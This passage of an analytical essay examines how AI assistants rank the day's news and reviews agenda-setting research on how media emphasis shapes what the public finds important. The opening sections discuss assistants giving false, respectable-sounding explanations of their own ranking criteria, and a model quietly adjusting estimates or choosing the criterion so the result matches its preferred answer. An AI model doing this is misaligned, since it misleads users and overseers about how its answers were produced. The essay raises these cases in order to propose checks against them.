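All the arguments for disclosure assume that the assistant states its criterion correctly, but models often describe their own priorities poorly, as they did in Trienes and colleagues' tests of summaries. An assistant that says "I ranked these by deaths" may be giving the reason a thoughtful person would give, even if something else shaped the list. A false explanation could be worse than none, because a user who hears a respectable reason has less cause to look further.

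The specimen answer that ranked by deaths has this fault. It put the war first, with about 2,000 deaths over the past month, but malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or about 50,000 a month, and heart disease kills many more. Ranked only by deaths, the war should not have come near the top. The answer also used an unstated criterion, that a candidate must be the kind of event that makes the news. A more accurate version would be "Of the stories in today's news, the war has killed the most people over the past month."

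That version also describes the list rather than the assistant's reasons, so a user can check it by looking up the death tolls, even if the model cannot identify why it picked the war. Assistants could avoid many false explanations by stating what order a list follows instead of why they chose it. This works less well for omissions, because a user can check that four listed stories are in order of deaths but would have to search the rest of the news to learn whether a story with more deaths was left out.

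A more thorough remedy is for the assistant, the user or the company to write down the ranking criterion before the search, for instance "deaths expected over the next twelve months, among wars and disasters now under way". The assistant then looks for candidates that could score highly, so it searches for humanitarian emergencies instead of "top news". It finds a figure and a source for each candidate, and an ordinary program sorts them. The famine comes first with 30,000 expected deaths, ahead of the war, which will kill 24,000 people if it continues at its present rate. The earthquake drops to the bottom because most of its deaths have already happened.

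Here the statement "ranked by expected deaths" is true of the procedure. The user does not have to trust the model's account of how it produced the ranking, because the program sorted only by that number. The result may also differ from what the assistant would have said unprompted, which is a good sign that the criterion affected the ranking. If the famine never ranked above the war under any criterion, there would be reason to suspect that the model was adjusting the scores to fit the answer it would have given anyway.

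A model could do that by picking a low estimate of the expected deaths for the famine and a high one for the war. It could also choose the criterion to get a particular result, since its training data may already cover the war before it searches. Having the user or the company write the criterion prevents the model from choosing it that way, but the company then has to defend its choice, as it would any default. The search can still miss a famine that few outlets have covered, and models follow written criteria imperfectly, as o3 did in the newsroom trial.

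Settling the criterion first also takes longer, though the delay matters less for a briefing that the assistant prepares overnight. For typed questions, some of the necessary tools already exist. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature with GPT-5.4 Thinking that can show the user a plan at the start, so that the user can redirect the model while it works. If the plan for a news question included the criterion, such as the number of deaths in the past month, a user who cared more about the next twenty years could say so before the assistant finished applying it.

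Outsiders can change one detail of a report to check whether an assistant follows its stated criterion, as in the paired test with Italy and Bangladesh. If the assistant says it ranks by deaths, moving the earthquake from one country to the other should not change the ranking, but raising the toll from 400 to 4,000 should move the earthquake above the war.

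## Effects on what the public pays attention to

If an assistant leads with a war and leaves out a famine, it immediately affects what one person reads that morning. Millions of such answers could also affect *issue salience*, how important an issue seems to a person or a public at a given time. The main reason to expect this is that newspapers and television seem to have had the same effect. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Researchers have tested in several ways whether the press influences what people think about.

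### The Chapel Hill study

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared voters' concerns with the news they were getting. According to Weiss's *Agenda-Setting Theory* (2009), they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should do something about. They also analysed the political news in four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. The issues given the most space, time and prominence were almost exactly the ones voters named most, with a correlation of about 0.97.

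That number covers only five broad issues, including foreign policy and law and order, and it pools all 100 voters, so it doesn't show that people who read mainly one paper adopted its priorities. Even so, most later comparisons have found correlations of 0.5 or more.

McCombs and Shaw concluded that voters learn from the news how much weight to give an issue, but the correlation would be just as high if editors were following the voters. Weiss notes that outlets use ratings and market research to find out what audiences want. Events could also have driven both news coverage and voters' priorities. The United States had about half a million soldiers in Vietnam in 1968, and parents with a son of military age had reason to think the war mattered regardless of how much newspapers covered it.

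Studies over longer periods can show whether coverage or concern changed first, but they don't rule out a common cause. Over the 1960s, news magazines' coverage correlated at 0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, but a war that grows for years could raise both coverage and concern.

### Newscasts with added stories

An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher decides what people see. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of the New Haven area $20 to watch television news at Yale on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had inserted old stories about a chosen problem into the middle of it, usually removing another story to make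 room. Participants rated the importance of national problems the day before the first newscast and 24 hours after the last.

In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems in the first group and kept roughly the same rank in the other. A second experiment, three months later, had three groups of 14 or 15. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average.

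The changes in rank make the effect look larger than it was. After adjustment for people's starting scores, the defence group in the first experiment ended 1.69 points above the control group on a scale from 4 to 20, about a tenth of the range. Defence presumably rose four places on so small a change because several problems had similar scores.

The groups were also very small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals. They told participants not to watch network news at home, so the added stories competed with less other news than usual. Still, two experiments gave similar results for defence, and random assignment makes it much harder to argue that concern produced the coverage.

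Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers gave the emphasized problems more weight when they judged the president's performance. Because of this effect, called *priming*, emphasizing a problem can affect what people think of a politician even if the news never mentions them.

### Articles published in randomly chosen weeks

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a similar test outside the laboratory. The researchers spent nearly five years recruiting 48 mostly small US news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trial. In each of 35 experiments, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked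 one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual.

The trial added about three articles per experiment. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote an average of 13,166 more posts in the policy area than they otherwise would have. King and colleagues report this as an increase of 62.7%, but that figure compares a week's extra posts with one average day's volume. Compared with the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%. The effect was largest on the first day, at 19.4%, and had fallen to about zero by the sixth.

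The number of different authors posting about the subject rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts did not come only from people who were already discussing it. Democrats and Republicans responded by similar amounts, as did men and women and people in different regions. The mix of opinions in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles.

The trial is strong evidence that coverage changes what people discuss in public. It is weaker evidence about salience, since people can post about water policy without thinking it more important than before. Twitter users are also not representative of the public. The researchers chose mostly quiet weeks, and the effect might be smaller when a big story is competing for attention. The effect might also be larger for a bigger outlet. After *The New York Times* unexpectedly reported on fracking and drinking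 water, posts about water quality and related issues rose by more than 300% in a day. That was a single case, however, with no randomly chosen control week.

An assistant could easily miss three articles from small outlets. If people got much of their news from assistants instead of reading it directly, the assistants' searches might determine whether such articles start a wider discussion. But the articles could also spread through the outlets' own readers and followers.

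### When software selects the stories

People might discount a ranking that they know software produced. Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, tested how labels on a news feed affect people's sense of what matters. The final sample was 785 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw three screenshots made to look like Google News, with eight headlines in each. Some people saw six headlines about abortion and none about drugs, and the rest saw six about drugs and none about abortion. Nobody could click through to the articles.

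The feed had one of three labels: "top stories", "most viewed" or "recommended", with a note that users of the site had recommended the stories as important. Participants then listed the most important problems facing the nation. An issue scored 1 if it came first on a person's list, less if it came lower, and 0 if the person left it out.

Only 10.8% of participants mentioned the issue their feed had emphasized, compared with 4.6% who mentioned the issue it had left out. The average gap in score between the two issues was 0.072 under the "top stories" label and 0.027 under the other two labels combined. The label had a small effect, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the gap.

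The label "Top stories" did not indicate that an algorithm had chosen the articles. Bryanov treats it as representing both Google's ranking software and the mainstream press whose articles the software ranks, and acknowledges that trust in Google might explain part of the effect. The experiment compared the label only with labels that credited other users, so it can't show whether people would give more weight to a list from a newspaper editor than to the same list from software.

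"Top stories" most affected people who believed that news organizations choose stories by their importance to society. Their average gap was 0.114, compared with 0.030 among more sceptical people. This could matter for assistants, because a user who asks "What is the most important news today?" has good reason to think that the assistant chose the stories it lists by importance. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a user who knows how doubtful that standard is would be less affected by the list.

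In a second test, the same participants saw a technology feed with both artificial intelligence regulation and cybersecurity, one above the other. The order had no significant overall effect. About 32% mentioned the upper issue and 31% the lower one, though "top stories" again did better than the other labels. Leaving an issue out may therefore affect salience more than moving it down the list. But Bryanov suspects that participants did not realize the order meant anything, and a numbered list of the day's most important stories would make the ranking much clearer.

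### Dutch users of a voice assistant

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), University of Amsterdam researchers surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands every day for a week in October 2021. Of these, 112 already got their news mainly from Google Assistant, 126 used Facebook and 114 used the website of NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster. Each day, participants could list up to five important issues facing the country and up to five in the news.

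The researchers measured agreement by checking whether the issue a person named was among the day's five most common answers. They did this for broad topics and for specific events, and compared each answer with everyone's answers and with those of people using the same channel. They expected the most agreement among NOS users, because the NOS site shows everybody much the same news, and the least among Facebook users, with Google Assistant users in between.

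The results did not support that prediction. Facebook and NOS users did not differ significantly, while Google Assistant users agreed less in most comparisons. The results also did not support the researchers' predictions that trust in a channel and attention to its news would strengthen its effect on what people thought important.

The lower agreement is a reason to do more research, but it isn't good evidence that assistants scatter attention. Nobody assigned participants to a channel, so people with unusual concerns may have been more likely to get news from a smart speaker. Assistant users could also have gotten news elsewhere. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and they caution that the confidence intervals for different channels overlapped.

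The survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, Google Assistant mostly passed on snippets from news outlets, whereas today's assistants search many pages and write their own summaries. The result might apply better to a spoken briefing with a personal choice of sources than to a chatbot's answer.

### Persuasion and salience

Experiments with newer chatbots can measure whether a conversation changes people's opinions without measuring whether it changes what they think is important. In one experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a version of Claude that argued undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition at state colleges. Support rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was still 0.21 points after five weeks. A video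 of a teacher making the case had nearly the same effect.

A participant could come to support the tuition policy and still think immigration is a minor issue. Similarly, a chatbot that put immigration first in every news summary might make people think the issue is more important without changing their view of tuition fees.

Experiments with news outlets suggest that news can also change what people know with little effect on their opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with the German news site Focus Online, with about 15,000 people in total. The experiments compared the effects of true and false news about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether the news was true or false had large effects on people's factual beliefs but almost none on their political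 attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. Neither result shows how important people thought crime or the economy was.

A direct test of a chatbot's effect on salience would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups a daily summary from the same assistant for a week, but include a continuing famine in only one group's summaries. A day or two after the last summary, they would ask everyone to name the most important problems in the world. If the effect were as large as in Bryanov's first test, a study with about 290 people in each group would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting it.

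### From 2.5 billion messages to news questions

Minici and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in 2025, and estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of queries to language models seek news. Multiplying these gives

$$2.5 \text{ billion} \times 0.013 \approx 32 \text{ million}$$

$$2.5 \text{ billion} \times 0.05 = 125 \text{ million}$$

messages a day. Even the lower number would be large for a news service, but it counts messages, not people. Somebody who asks one question about an election and then nine follow-ups could add ten to the total.

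The percentages are also rough. Minici and colleagues lacked ChatGPT's own records, so they searched three public collections of chatbot conversations for wording typical of news requests, which gave shares of 4.99%, 2.29% and 1.31%. People who let researchers publish their chats may not be typical users, and much of the data dates from 2023, when many chatbots could not search the web. The researchers kept only English conversations, while the 2.5 billion messages were in many languages.

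Minici and colleagues call their percentages a lower bound. A keyword search would miss questions about the news that don't contain the word "news", such as "Why is petrol so expensive this week?" But it could also count requests for fiction, such as "Write a news report about a dragon attack", so the true share might be lower. The total also excludes other companies' assistants, AI summaries in search engines, and briefings that arrive without a new question.

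In most of these messages, the user had probably already decided which topic deserved attention, as in "What's the latest on the Gaza war?" The estimate doesn't separate such requests from salience questions like "What is the most important news today?" Guessing that a tenth of the news messages were salience questions gives about 3 million to 12 million a day, and guessing a hundredth gives about 320,000 to 1.25 million.

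### More uniform or more scattered attention

Some people expect assistants to make public attention more uniform, because a few models would choose the news for everybody. Others expect attention to become more divided, because the models differ and each user may get a personal briefing.

A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people saw the same lead story. Suppose everybody reads one of ten equally popular newspapers. If each paper leads with a different story, the chance is 10%. If seven of them share a lead, it is 52%, because there is a 49% chance that both people read one of the seven and a 3% chance that both read the same one of the other three. Now suppose everybody switches to one of four assistants, which have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of users:

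| How people get their lead story | Chance that two people have the same one |
|---|---|
| Ten papers with different leads | 10% |
| Ten papers, seven with the same lead | 52% |
| Four assistants with different leads | 42% |
| Four assistants, the two largest with the same lead | 66% |
| Four assistants with different leads, half of each one's users getting a lead nobody else has | 10.5% |

The same four assistants could make public attention more uniform or more scattered, depending on what they replaced. Four assistants with different lead stories would create more shared attention than ten papers with different lead stories, but less than ten papers that mostly follow the same news agency. Choosing lead stories for each user would then undo most of this concentration of attention.

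AI assistants will make public attention more uniform only if a few of them serve most people, each gives its users much the same stories, and those users don't get different stories by reading other news. They will scatter attention only if their answers differ in the stories they include, not just in the links, and differ more than the newspapers and social media feeds people would otherwise have used.

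Minici and colleagues provide some evidence for uniformity. The models in their audit drew on fewer outlets than Google News did. The researchers also told each model that it was helping a reader who was rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and on the left or the right, in all sixteen combinations. None of these descriptions made a significant difference to the range of outlets, their political leaning or their factual reliability.

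But the researchers supplied the topic each time. A model could use the same outlets to answer a rich reader and a poor one about sea-level rise, and still choose different subjects for each in a general briefing. A few words about the reader are also a much weaker form of personalization than months of stored chats. In Geiß's Norwegian study, where chatbots had more freedom to choose which issues to emphasize, personal details did shift their answers.

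The evidence for scattering has a similar gap. Models often share less than a tenth of their sources when they answer the same question, but different sources can carry the same agency report. The Dutch survey measured people's priorities directly, but it couldn't show that the assistant caused the disagreement.

Neither prediction has good evidence yet. The most plausible outcome is a mixture, in which plain questions lead most people to the same few large stories while personal briefings spread the rest of their attention across different stories. If briefings became the usual way to get news, the spreading effect would probably be stronger, unless companies reserved space in them for general news.

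It isn't obvious which outcome would be worse. The Dutch researchers worry that people who don't share a sense of the main problems will find it harder to agree on policies to address them. But if everybody's assistant leaves out the same famine, the public will agree on an agenda that omits it. With more varied selections, at least some people would hear about the famine and could tell others.

### Publishers who write for assistants

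Publishers could also change what they cover to suit assistants. Outlets tend to supply what they learn audiences want, which is Weiss's point about ratings and market research. Social media has already had some influence of this kind. For instance, Harcup and O'Neill's latest list of news values includes "shareability".

An assistant could have a similar influence even if nobody at the company intended it. Suppose it tends to pick stories with a death toll in the first sentence. Publishers notice that it cites such stories more often, so they write more of them. The assistant then finds and picks more of these stories, which seems to confirm the publishers' choice.

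How quickly this happens depends on how much publishers care about citations. Let *p* be the share of published stories that open with a death toll, and suppose the assistant is twice as likely to pick one of these as any other story. Their share of its picks is then

$$s = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If *p* is 20%, *s* is 33%. If publishers then close a tenth of the gap between what they publish and what the assistant picks each year, *p* rises from 20% to about 27% in five years. If they close half the gap each year, it rises to about 60%. In this model, *p* keeps rising towards 100% because nothing counteracts the increase.

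Several things would probably limit how far publishers tailor their coverage to AI assistants. Only some stories have a death toll to report, and readers who come directly to a site may want something else. Publishers also can't count on an assistant's preferences lasting, as Reddit's sudden loss of ChatGPT citations in August 2026 showed. A newspaper that had reorganized its coverage to suit ChatGPT's earlier searches would have wasted much of the effort.

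Citations may also bring little money. Minici and colleagues cite Pew research from July 2025 finding that Google users were significantly less likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. A publisher that gets neither a visit nor a licensing fee has little reason to write for the assistant and some reason to block it. Campaign groups, by contrast, benefit whenever an assistant repeats their message, even if nobody visits the page. They may therefore adapt sooner than newspapers, and parties that optimize their material for chatbots already seem to be doing so.

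Newsrooms' use of language models could strengthen the loop. Minici and colleagues warn of compounding effects if news organizations use these models to generate articles. The effects could also compound earlier, when a model suggests leads to a reporter. If that model undervalued slow disasters, the reporter would hear of fewer of them, and an assistant with the same weakness might pass over the few articles that appeared.

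The evidence that people try to get their material into assistants' answers is stronger than the evidence that assistants have changed what ordinary newspapers cover. Researchers could look for such a change by comparing outlets that block assistants with similar outlets that allow them. If only the outlets that allow assistants shifted their coverage towards what assistants cite, a likely explanation would be that they were adapting to assistants. The comparison would be imperfect, since outlets that block assistants may differ in other ways.

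### The case for small effects

Few people use chatbots as a main source of news, and chatbot users tend to follow the news closely, so they will often have seen a major story, such as a war, on a front page before an assistant mentions it. Chatbots also draw on the same press, and in Norway they emphasized much the same election issues as news sites did. Assistants therefore have little effect on what people pay attention to when they repeat front-page stories those people have already read.

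A rough calculation suggests how small the effect might be. The Reuters Institute's figures imply that about 3.5% of people use chatbots to get the latest news. In Bryanov's first test, participants were 6.2 percentage points more likely to mention an emphasized issue than an omitted one. If every chatbot emphasized the same issue, and the effect was the same as in that test, the share of the whole population naming it would rise by

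$$0.035 \times 6.2 \approx 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

When a tenth of the people in a poll of 1,000 name an issue, the margin of error is nearly 2 points, so the poll could not detect the change. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about persuasion. Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were talking to them, but campaigns would first have to get voters to talk to them.

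The calculation could easily be wrong. Bryanov measured the effect immediately after one look at a feed. It might fade by the next day, or grow if people saw the same emphasis every morning. If five times as many people got the latest news from chatbots and repetition doubled the effect, the result would be about 2 percentage points, ten times the original estimate.

Weiss's summary of the research suggests that some users would resist an assistant's influence, since people who distrust a source or disagree with its choice of stories are less likely to adopt its priorities. People who follow the news closely may be better placed to notice a strange choice, but they would notice a missing famine only if they already knew about it.

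Assistants might have the most influence on people who would otherwise see no news. Even an assistant that exactly copied a newspaper's front page would give them new information about what matters. In that case, the assistant would be extending the press's influence rather than replacing it with its own.

The calculation also leaves out people who pass stories on. Someone who follows the news closely may learn little from an assistant but still mention one of its stories to friends who don't follow the news. A reporter who asks an assistant what matters could have a much larger effect, because a single answer might lead to an article. In the trial by King and colleagues, about three extra articles produced 13,166 posts.
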